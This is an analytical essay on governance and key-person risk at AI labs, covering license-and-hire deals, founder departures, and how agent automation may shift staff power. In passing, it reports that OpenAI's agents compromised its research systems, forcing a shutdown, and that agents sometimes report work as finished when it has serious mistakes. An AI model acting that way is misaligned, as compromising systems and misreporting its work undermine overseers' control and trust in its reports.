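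The trust already existed when the change went ahead. It may have been too weak to stop the change, but the trustees may equally have agreed that pausing alone would achieve little. A company that stops while its rivals continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops. The board also had wide legal discretion. Anthropic's charter commits it to the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", and directors could honestly believe that either keeping or dropping the promise was compatible with this.

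So the episode shows how little protection a voluntary policy gives. There was no clear legal limit for key people to defy. OpenAI's commitments to California, by contrast, are enforceable in court. Anthropic could have put its pause commitments into its charter and required a supermajority, or the trust's consent, to change them. Such a rule would have been hard to fix if it was badly written, which may be one reason companies prefer to put such promises in policies.

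On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they did not return until July 1, as Lawfare recounted that October. Founder votes and trustee appointments had no bearing on the order. A staff threat to resign would not have helped much either, because it would have hurt Anthropic, not the department.

Like the attorneys general in OpenAI's case, the department could impose a decision because it did not depend on the company's people. This is strong evidence that law can bind key people, but the order rested on public law, which applies whatever a company's charter says. Class F would have made no difference if it had existed then. The order kept two finished models off the market for 19 days, but the same founders and directors could still decide what Anthropic would build next.

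## Inflection and Windsurf: hiring the people without buying the company

A trust or a special share can settle who governs an AI developer, but neither can keep its staff from working for someone else. In a license-and-hire deal, a larger firm hires a company's leading staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a Californian chatbot developer, and hired almost everyone there. Google made one in July 2025 with Windsurf, which made AI tools for programmers, and hired its leaders. Microsoft's 2023 job offers to OpenAI's staff had helped them defeat their board, but Inflection and Windsurf agreed to the departures and received large payments. These payments help to test the key-people view, because a firm that needed only the people had no obvious reason to pay the company they were leaving.

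### Microsoft and Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, started Inflection in 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Its chatbot, Pi, specialized in supportive conversation. Investors valued the company at $4 billion when it was barely a year old, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026), but Pi never built a large audience.

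On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that Suleyman would run its consumer AI division, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Most of Inflection's 70 employees went with them, as Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported. Hoffman stayed on Inflection's board.

Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), investigated the deal. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes five parts of it, and most of the amounts come from press reports.

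| Part of the deal | Reported amount | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Job offers | Undisclosed | Moved almost all the staff to Microsoft |
| Non-exclusive license | $620 million | Let Microsoft use Inflection's existing technology, which Inflection still owned |
| Waiver and release | $33 million | Ended any claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the hiring |
| Line of credit | $140 million | Helped Inflection pay its running costs |
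| Transition services | Undisclosed | Lent some of the former staff back to Inflection for a time |

Both companies confirmed the license and waiver fees, according to Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion*. The headline figure came from an insider and also included staff pay, which would put the pay packages at roughly $350 million or more. Suleyman's package included Microsoft shares that he would receive over ten years.

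Inflection promised investors $1.50 for every dollar they had put into its first funding round and $1.10 for every dollar in the second. The rounds had raised $225 million and $1.3 billion, so paying everyone in full would have cost about $1.77 billion, far more than Microsoft paid. Inflection could probably use money it had raised but not spent, as The Information suggested in a report quoted in Siegler's *This is Expensive Coffee*. But an internal document seen by Fast Company put the cost of buying back shares at only $380 million. That is close to the $338 million due to the first round, so the document may leave out much of the second. Either way, the investors made a small gain on a company they had hoped would be worth many times more.

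Inflection then got rid of much of what it had needed to build large models. Microsoft took over some of its computing capacity, and Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Inflection was asking its cloud supplier, CoreWeave, for a partial refund. The new chief executive, Sean White, hired a new leadership team, bought two small companies and concentrated on selling AI to businesses. In August 2024 Inflection announced that it would limit free use of Pi.

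Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) reports that White said the company would still train models but would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million chips. In July 2026 the company tried again to win consumers with Pi Journeys, which Inflection AI (2026) described as help for people going through changes such as parenthood or a new career. By August it had about 60 staff, nearly as many as before the deal, but had raised no new funding. Its retreat from the largest models may be due as much to the loss of money and chips as to the loss of Suleyman's team.

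### Google and Windsurf

In May 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, but OpenAI later confirmed to Fortune (2025) that its exclusive right to negotiate had expired. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that the deal collapsed partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. OpenAI's contract with a third company therefore helped stop a purchase that both OpenAI and Windsurf seem to have wanted.

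On July 11 Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff left for Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *OpenAI loses out as Google hires Windsurf's CEO and top talent* reported that Google's $2.4 billion covered a non-exclusive license and several years of their pay. ETCentric's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf Following Google Licensing Deal* noted that Google took no shares in Windsurf.

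About 200 employees stayed behind. Walker's *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* (2025) explained that such a license fee reaches shareholders as a dividend. That is good for investors, but startup employees usually earn their shares gradually and get none until they have worked for a year. Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* later reported that staff who had already earned shares would be paid for them. It was still unclear what the others would get, and most of the staff had apparently not completed a year.

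The investors left more than $100 million in the company, according to *More details emerge on how Windsurf's VCs and founders got paid*. One source said the investors took about $1.1 billion, while another said the founders had contributed equally to the money left behind. That money was enough to pay all the remaining employees at the share price implied by Google's deal, but paying them at once would have left the company with less cash to operate just after it lost its founders.

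Three days after Google's deal, Cognition, which makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced that it was buying the rest of Windsurf, including its products, intellectual property and more than 350 business customers. Cognition said every Windsurf employee would share in the proceeds, and that it would count all the shares for their work so far as fully earned, even for those who had been there less than a year.

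Seven weeks later Cognition reported that the two companies' combined annual revenue from businesses had risen by more than 30%. That total includes sales of both Devin and Windsurf, so Windsurf may have lost some customers even though the total rose. Even so, a rival thought the business was worth buying without its founders. Windsurf's customers, unlike Maurice Saatchi's clients, were paying for software that still worked after Mohan left.

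Google had made a similar deal in 2024 with the chatbot company Character.AI, rehiring its founders and licensing its technology. Meta went further with Scale AI, which supplies training data, paying $14 billion for 49% of the company and hiring its chief executive, Alex Wang (Fortune, 2025).

The chipmaker Nvidia made an even larger deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designs chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia got a non-exclusive license, Groq's chief executive Jonathan Ross, and most of its software engineers and hardware designers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nvidia’s $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*. National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* noted that Reuters put the price closer to $17 billion. Groq kept its cloud computing business and in August 2026 announced that it was raising another $350 million, partly from Nvidia.

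### Why know-how can move

Some of an AI team's knowledge is tacit, meaning people can use it but can't fully write it down. White told Tech Brew that people passed around the knowledge needed to successfully train very large models in something like "alchemical texts", because the published papers did not cover it. The transition agreement supports this, since Inflection still owned all its code and models but its new staff needed help from the engineers who had left.

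A team that moves together also keeps its shared habits. The CMA found that the people Microsoft hired had established projects and ways of working, and could start on its products immediately. Hiring 70 strangers would not have given Microsoft such a team. This fits what Jaravel and colleagues found about close-knit teams of inventors.

Rajan and Zingales expected rapid innovation to protect technology companies, but it helps a company only if most of its people stay. The CMA noted that AI technology can quickly become obsolete unless a skilled team keeps developing it. Nearly all of Inflection's team left, so the fast pace of the field hurt Inflection even though it owned the code.

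The law does little to keep such teams in place. Both startups were in California, where courts won't enforce most non-compete agreements, so an engineer can resign and join a competitor right away. She may not take files or reveal trade secrets, which are valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep confidential, but she will still remember which training methods worked.

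xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how hard it is to use trade-secret law against a company that hires such people. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company accused OpenAI of poaching its staff to get confidential information, including source code. Two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had transferred code to their own devices after meeting OpenAI's recruiters, according to the complaint.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not make a new employer liable just because a recruit stole trade secrets. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden, said in a comment posted by the firm that "hiring from a competitor is not the same as stealing trade secrets from one". xAI could try to show either that OpenAI itself had knowingly acquired or used the secrets, or that it had induced the engineers to take them. OpenAI argued in its brief that the complaint did neither.

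Judge Rita Lin agreed in February 2026, writing that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged" the engineers to copy the code, Daily Journal reported. According to Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026), she thought xAI had sued the wrong party, even if the employees had stolen a great deal. xAI's lawyers objected that they could not have evidence of encouragement before discovery, when each side must hand over documents. Lin let them try again, but Tishler (2026) warned that they would need to do more.

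The second complaint relied on the questions OpenAI asked Li while recruiting him. On June 15 Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) adds that xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. xAI has appealed.

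If xAI had reached a trial on a claim that OpenAI used its secrets, it would also have faced the problem that Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* discusses, which is how to prove that a particular stolen file or method shaped something inside an advanced AI model. A training method is harder to recognize than copied code because its effects are spread across billions of numbers, and a competitor might have arrived at the same method independently.

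### What the payments bought

Microsoft paid Inflection $653 million. If people can leave freely and trade-secret suits are so hard to win, it might have made its job offers without paying Inflection anything. The CMA found that the job offers were conditional on the waiver, so Microsoft wanted Inflection and its shareholders to give up their claims before it hired anyone.

One reason is that hiring a whole company is legally riskier than hiring two engineers. Suleyman was Inflection's chief executive and owed it a fiduciary duty. Shareholders might have argued that he breached this duty by helping to move the staff to another company, and that Microsoft had helped him do so. The $33 million was explicitly to settle claims of this general kind.

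Microsoft probably also paid much of the $620 million license fee to avoid lawsuits. It told the CMA that it took the license so its new staff could use their know-how without risking litigation. A Microsoft source told The Information that the license would guard against lawsuits by Inflection's investors, even if Microsoft never used the software.

There is less evidence that Microsoft wanted the technology for its own sake. It told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or the brand. It did get the right to sell access to Inflection's model through its cloud service, and White claimed the license had enabled Microsoft to train very large models. But White was selling the same technology, and Microsoft had built large language models before. The CMA thought the license and the team were worth more together because the team could continue its earlier work without a break.

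Technology seems to have mattered more at Groq. By March 2026 Nvidia had announced it was building Groq's technology into a new computing platform. Engineers can't recreate a finished chip design from memory in a few weeks, and patents may stop them from using it at a new employer.

A buyer may also pay to keep the goodwill of investors, who fund the startups it will want to deal with later. Inflection expected to spend $380 million buying back shares. If all of that came from Microsoft, it was about 58% of the license and waiver fees. But a buyer could use the same dollar to pay for a license, persuade a shareholder to sign the waiver and keep that shareholder willing to do business again, so goodwill shouldn't be added to the other two purposes as a separate cost. The published figures for Windsurf don't even separate the license fee from the new employees' pay.

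People join startups for modest salaries partly because they expect their shares to pay off if the company succeeds. Founders are supposed to look after as many employees as possible when they sell the company. Daniel Dart, a venture capitalist, told Fortune that "if that social compact fails, the whole system fails". If employees come to expect founders to leave without them, they will ask for more cash, which young companies can't easily afford.

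People and legal rights can each have a price. Suppose a team is worth $1 billion to a buyer if it can use its old code immediately, but only $700 million if it has to rebuild the code and might face a lawsuit. The company can charge up to $300 million for a license and a release from legal claims, because above that price the buyer does better by hiring the team without the company's consent. The team's pay must come out of the remaining $700 million, which the company can't claim because it doesn't own the people.

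On this account, the simplest form of the key-people view is wrong, because legal rights can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars even after nearly everyone has decided to leave. Inflection's shareholders received compensation for those rights, but the rights did not keep the team at the company. According to the CMA, Inflection considered focusing on business customers, and chose the deal after Suleyman had said what he wanted. The board and shareholders had to approve the license and the waiver, but Suleyman had considerable real authority over the choice.

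### How competition authorities responded

American law requires companies to submit most acquisitions for antitrust review. Hiring a company's staff and taking a non-exclusive license to its technology usually avoids this requirement, so large technology firms have another reason to prefer such deals.

In Britain, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which the law defines as all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had not, because each employee had chosen to resign, no offer depended on how many others accepted, and Inflection still owned its products. It said it had obtained "factors of production" on the open market, as any employer may.

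The CMA disagreed in September 2024. It held that a team with the relevant know-how could be an enterprise even without other assets, and that Inflection's team had continued at least its consumer AI work at Microsoft. The license reinforced this conclusion, but the CMA would have reached it from the transfer of the team and its know-how alone. The CMA thus accepted much of the key-people view, while Microsoft stressed legal ownership.

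The CMA still cleared the deal. Inflection's UK revenue was too small to trigger a review, so the CMA relied on the share of visits to chatbot websites. Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of these visits, counting OpenAI's ChatGPT as Microsoft's, but Inflection contributed no more than 5 percentage points. Competitors could easily copy the features of Inflection's chatbot, Pi, and the business customers who had considered Inflection's models saw no particular advantage in them. By the same reasoning, the CMA could object if a dominant company hired a stronger rival's team.

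American authorities have moved more slowly. In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said the agency had begun to examine whether companies structured these deals to avoid review. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked Nvidia about its Groq deal and later called such deals "de facto mergers". In September *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on a Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia had designed the deal to escape antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, which remains independent.

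The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq* says the department might fine Nvidia but would probably not require it to undo the deal, and might find no wrongdoing. Undoing a deal like this would be difficult in any case because, although a court can order a company to sell a factory or give up a license, it can't order several hundred engineers to go back to their old jobs and work well together.

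### A mission left behind

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, so its case also shows what can happen to a mission written into a charter. Its charter committed it to using AI to "improve human well-being and productivity" and to benefiting current and future generations. Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) wrote in *An Inflection point* that they chose this form because AI needed a "responsible, safety-first approach", and called it a modest step in the right direction.

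Inflection still had that purpose after the deal. White told Tech Brew that he kept Pi going partly to carry it out, and that the company's legal form gives people grounds to ask why they should trust it. But Inflection had stopped trying to build the most advanced AI. The people who had written the purpose were continuing their work on consumer AI at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, and none of the published terms made Microsoft adopt it. Suleyman and his colleagues no longer had the same legal duty, even if they kept the same values.

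Inflection's directors could honestly have thought the deal was good for the mission. Pi was struggling, and the company would benefit nobody if it ran out of money. If the directors were wrong, only the shareholders could have sued, and they had little reason to because they were getting their money back.

A mission guardian with a veto could do more. In the example above, the license and release are worth $300 million to the buyer. A guardian could ask for safety commitments in place of some of that money, such as outside testing of any model the team builds. The buyer would have reason to agree if those commitments cost it less than going without the license. At Anthropic, directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could use their votes to press for such terms. The OpenAI Foundation must approve the sale of a material part of the company's assets, but it is less clear that a non-exclusive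 license would count as a sale.

The guardian's bargaining power would depend on how much the team needed its old code and models, and it would shrink quickly. If the guardian refused to sign and the team left anyway, the company would have aging technology and few people who knew how to improve it.

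## When founders leave: Thinking Machines, Safe Superintelligence, xAI and OpenAI

Microsoft paid Inflection well for agreeing to lose its staff. More often, founders leave an AI lab one or two at a time, and the lab gets nothing. This has happened at four labs: OpenAI; Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started; Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever started; and Elon Musk's xAI. All four survived the departures, though xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

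### What a lab with a mission can lose

Investors usually think of key-person risk as a loss of skill. A researcher who knows why last spring's training run failed takes that knowledge to her next job, and the colleagues who worked closely with her become less productive. The research on deaths and departures suggests that such losses do the most harm at small, young companies.

A lab can also lose the people most committed to its mission. Their replacements may train models just as well but be less willing to delay a release after a bad safety test. Outsiders may not notice, because the products keep improving. These losses can also compound, because the people who care most about the mission are the most likely to resign when the company neglects it, and each such resignation leaves a staff that objects a little less to the next compromise.

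A founder who stays can also do damage. If nobody can remove a founder whose aims change, the lab may drift from its mission even if it keeps its skill. Giving founders extra votes to protect them from impatient investors makes this danger worse, so guarding against one kind of key-person risk may increase another.

The table gives the best-known departures from the four labs.

| Lab | When | Who left | What they did next |
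|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2018 | Elon Musk | Founded xAI in 2023 |
| OpenAI | By early 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, with five others | Founded Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Founded Safe Superintelligence |
| OpenAI | 2024 | John Schulman | Joined Anthropic, then Thinking Machines |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Jan Leike | Joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI | 2024 | Mira Murati | Founded Thinking Machines |
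| Safe Superintelligence | 2025 | Daniel Gross | Joined Meta |
| Thinking Machines | October 2025 | Andrew Tulloch | Joined Meta |
| Thinking Machines | January 2026 | Barret Zoph and Luke Metz | Returned to OpenAI |
| Thinking Machines | July 2026 | Lilian Weng | Returned to OpenAI |
| xAI | Mid-2024 | Kyle Kosic | Joined OpenAI |
| xAI | August 2025 | Igor Babuschkin | Started an investment firm focused on AI safety |
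| xAI | January to March 2026 | Greg Yang, Jimmy Ba, Yuhuai Wu, Manuel Kroiss, Ross Nordeen and others | Yang stopped because of illness; Ba and Wu announced no new job when they left |

### Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence

Thinking Machines had plenty of money when its founders began to leave. Exame's *Executivos deixam startup de Mira Murati e retornam à OpenAI* (2026) reports that it had raised $2 billion in its first big funding round, at a $12 billion valuation. On January 14, 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Zoph, its chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, OpenAI said that Zoph, Metz and a third researcher, Sam Schoenholz, were coming back, and that it had been planning this for several weeks. The two announcements do not make clear who ended the relationship.

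Weng returned to OpenAI in July for a different reason. She had been seriously ill for months, and *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) described her as leaving the pressures of a startup for a more structured workplace. Her departure is not good evidence of what she thought of Thinking Machines' strategy. It does show an advantage that large rivals have besides pay, since a company with thousands of staff can cope with one person's illness more easily than a startup can.

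The loss of three founders did not stop the company from developing a product, though outsiders can't tell whether it delayed one. Murati named Soumith Chintala as Zoph's successor in the same message that announced Zoph's exit. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June she previewed the company's "interaction models" in her first public appearance in 18 months. Murati also argued that AI has too few structural checks, which is interesting because she had seen in 2023 how little a board's legal rights achieved without the staff's support.

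Safe Superintelligence depends even more on one person. Sutskever founded it in 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy, and Gross later went to Meta, according to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. But JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* had called Sutskever the primary reason that venture capitalists were putting in about $2 billion, when the company had about 20 employees and a website with little more than a 223-word mission statement.

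Investors continued to back Safe Superintelligence after Gross left. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that by August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion in all, employed more than 50 people and persuaded Nvidia to invest about $5 billion. The company had also gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

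The bigger change was in the company's plans. It had said it would release no products until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. In August 2026 one of its investors, Gavin Baker, said it would launch its first language model within days. Gross's departure does little to explain the change, because Sutskever had set the original aim and was still in charge. Globes reported that investors were thought to be pressing him to show progress. He may equally have had a research result worth releasing, or decided that the old plan was wrong. Whatever the reason, investors who had backed the company for Sutskever's judgment were unlikely to replace him for changing his mind.

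### xAI

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) reported that all eleven researchers who founded xAI with Musk had left by the end of March 2026. Six of the twelve founders, including Musk, remained after Ba and Wu resigned in February, so the other five left within about seven weeks.

xAI was already in a weak position before these exits. In January 2026, when most of the co-founders were still there, the website of its chatbot, Grok, had 3.4% of chatbot traffic, compared with 64.5% for ChatGPT. Musk wrote in March that the company had not been built properly the first time and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. The Financial Times reported that he had ordered layoffs and sent in executives from SpaceX and Tesla to audit it. Some of the founders may have left because the company was failing, and Musk may have pushed out others for the same reason.

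People gave several other explanations for the departures. Musk said that rapid growth had "required parting ways with some people", according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI’s Founding Team* (2026). Yang had Lyme disease. Vahid Kazemi, who worked on xAI's audio models but was not a founder, complained of regular 12-hour days and said that all AI labs were building the same thing.

SpaceX had bought xAI on February 2, before most of the late departures. In August it completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way of catching up. In November the group laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* (The Information).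 Musk could buy a new team or dismiss an old one without asking any co-founder, and his supervoting shares in SpaceX protected him from its other shareholders.

Ba had led AI safety at xAI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, still advised the company after Ba left, but an outside adviser has much less say over daily work than a founder who runs a team. In June a former engineer sued, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). This is only an allegation, and it doesn't show whether safety work got worse after the founders left.

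In September Musk echoed Dario Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, a month after telling Cursor's staff that he wanted to catch up. The two positions are compatible, because a coordinated slowdown would not require any developer to stop alone. But no co-founder remains to object if Musk drops one of them.

### OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's founders have left, though Sam Altman and Greg Brockman still run it. The group that left to found Anthropic included much of OpenAI's research and safety leadership. Dario Amodei had been a vice president of research, and Daniela Amodei vice president of safety and policy. They left over disagreements about safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team studying how to control highly advanced AI, now leads similar work at Anthropic.

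In 2024, at least, OpenAI's priorities seem to have changed before the people left. According to JNS, OpenAI concentrated more on products and revenue after ChatGPT's success, and Sutskever's team reportedly had fewer resources for safety research. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* described a similar complaint in early 2026. One person familiar with OpenAI's research said that original work was "quite tough" there and that life outside the central teams was increasingly political. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this and said that long-term, foundational research still received most of the company's computing power and investment.

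Even if a change in priorities caused the departures, the departures may have made the change harder to reverse. A safety leader who resigns can no longer argue in meetings or refuse to approve a plan. In November 2023, Amodei turned down a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI. The merger might have brought his group back into the company it had left.

OpenAI nevertheless did more visible safety work in 2026 than one might expect after losing so many safety leaders. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Later that month, OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). The time staff spent on safety and alignment,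 meaning work to make AI act as people intend, rose 77% between January and September.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, also called on AI companies to slow down and asked for mandatory safety rules. Pachocki had resigned in support of Altman on the first night of the 2023 crisis, so opposing the board then did not necessarily mean caring little about safety.

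The people who left may still have been important. OpenAI linked both the pause and the faster growth in safety work to the July attack on Hugging Face, and its agreement with two attorneys general may also have contributed. Nobody knows whether the safety leaders who left would have prevented the attack.

The departures from OpenAI may have affected its original purpose most by creating a rival, Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times judged that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by September 2026. The people who left over safety took their aims to a company that now has great influence over the industry, which they might not have gained by staying. But they also added a strong competitor to a race that both companies say they would like to slow. Whether this made humanity safer depends on how OpenAI would have behaved if they had stayed, and no evidence can settle that.

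OpenAI has also regained some of the people it lost. Zoph, Metz and Weng came back as employees, and Paul Christiano returned as a director of its foundation. Someone who leaves an AI lab may return within a year or two, which is another way these departures differ from the deaths that economists study.

### What stays behind

When a founder resigns, the company still owns its model weights, code and data, and its contracts for computing power remain in force. It also keeps its routines, such as the tests models must pass before release. These assets lose value at very different speeds. Model weights work just as well after a resignation, but competitors' models may surpass them within months. Code can remain useful for longer if somebody still understands why it works.

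Computing power is the easiest asset to sell or put to another use. Between May and October 2026, after all of Musk's co-founders had left, Anthropic made agreements to rent computing power from his AI group. It committed to pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029, and expected the cost to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is about $37 billion a year, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September. So Anthropic, whose founders have stayed together, depends partly on the data centers of a competitor that has lost nearly all of its founders. Musk's group may have had more computing power than it could use well without the people who had left.

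The same contracts also burden the buyer. thezvi puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If the founders left, their successors would inherit the obligation to pay for the computing capacity along with the capacity itself.

Routines can preserve some of the knowledge that people would otherwise take with them when they leave, and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) may soon preserve more. OpenAI reported in September that its agents had become very good at solving problems with its internal research systems. Several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with such problems, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Inflection's new staff, by contrast, had needed help from the engineers who had left.

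### Whether automated research weakens the staff

Staff have power over an AI lab because it needs them to build the next model. If AI can do more of that work, their threat to leave may weaken, and power may shift to whoever controls the computers that run the AI.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), contains some of the best evidence. In March, agents completed an estimated 23% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. By October, they completed 46%. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

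A walkout could still hurt a company whose researchers would trade 40% of their colleagues for agents, depending on how the agents are useful. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each produce one unit of research without agents. The median answer implies that 60 researchers with agents produce as much as 100 without them. If agents can only help people, each researcher with agents must produce about 1.67 units. If agents work entirely by themselves, they must add 40 units however many people there are.

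| Researchers who stay | Output without agents | Output if agents only help people | Output if agents work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 167 | 140 |
| 50 | 50 | 83 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

If agents only help people, the lab still loses half its output when half the staff walk out, but the amount lost rises from 50 units to 83, so the staff have become more valuable. If agents work alone, the same walkout removes 50 units out of 140, or 36%. If the agents improve until they produce 400 units by themselves, losing half the staff would reduce output by only 10%.

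OpenAI's agents seem to fall between these cases. They succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 25% of attempts to write code for the systems that run finished models for users. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to the September report. Agents also sometimes report that work is finished when it still contains serious mistakes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rise since March might partly reflect which tasks researchers chose to hand over.

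The evidence conflicts on how fast this is changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents inside OpenAI and Google can handle only much shorter tasks than influential forecasts had predicted, and that the gap is growing. Both could be right, because agents that fail at long projects can still speed up a lab by doing thousands of short tasks. But they would then still need people to divide up the work, so the staff would keep much of their power.

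Leaders who control a company's computing power can already stop work quickly. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Training fell sharply, and the company did not have to persuade each researcher to stop. If a board had the same control, and executives were willing to carry out its orders, it could enforce a pause that many staff opposed.

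A mission guardian who can block work only on a named model may redirect research without slowing it much. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, because early evidence suggested that it might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

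OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles to research shrink. If that happens, the property-rights theory will describe AI labs better than it described Saatchi & Saatchi. A researcher who resigns loses the use of her agents and the lab's computers that run them. At OpenAI's public prices, October's median use came to $2,400 a day, so replacing the agents would cost about $600,000 for 250 working days. A well-funded startup could pay that, but it could not easily buy the computing power to train a leading model or get access to the stronger models that labs keep for themselves.

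Wu saw an opportunity in the same technology when he left xAI, writing that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains". If he is right, agents make it easier for founders to leave, because they need to take fewer colleagues with them. But founders would still have to buy or rent the agents, perhaps from the company they had just left.

### Why judgment may stay scarce

There may be no general loss of staff power, because somebody still has to choose what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced in the first eight months of 2026. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But those who worked on the first stage of training had developed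 some ideas jointly with agents, and one said an agent had suggested important ones.

Good judgment could become more valuable if AI agents let researchers test many more ideas. Suppose one in ten ideas that an excellent researcher tests is useful, compared with one in twenty for an average researcher. If each can test 20 ideas a year, the excellent one finds two useful ideas and the average one finds one. If agents let each test 1,000, the difference grows from one useful idea to 50. A lab would then be hurt less by losing most of its engineers, but much more by losing the few people who choose ideas well.

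On this view, automation would concentrate staff power instead of ending it. A letter like the one 747 OpenAI employees signed in 2023 would worry a board less, but a few research leaders might have as much influence if they threatened to resign together. That would be worse for a company's mission in one respect, because a small group is less likely to include anyone who objects.

This advantage may not last. One OpenAI researcher said they were still better than AI at knowing which ideas deserved attention, but were not at all sure they would stay better for long. If agents overtake people at this too, the staff's power to leave won't protect their own interests or the mission, and it will matter even more who has legal control of the computers.

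### Remedies

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might fail to keep key staff. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the warning is one item in 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. Companies have legal reasons to list almost everything that could go wrong, so a risk's inclusion is weak evidence that it is likely.

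Such warnings also concern harm to investors. Shareholders might lose nothing if an equally skilled researcher who cared less about safety replaced one who had resigned over it. In its warning about its founders' decisions, Anthropic acknowledged that their commitment to the mission is a risk to investors as well as a strength.

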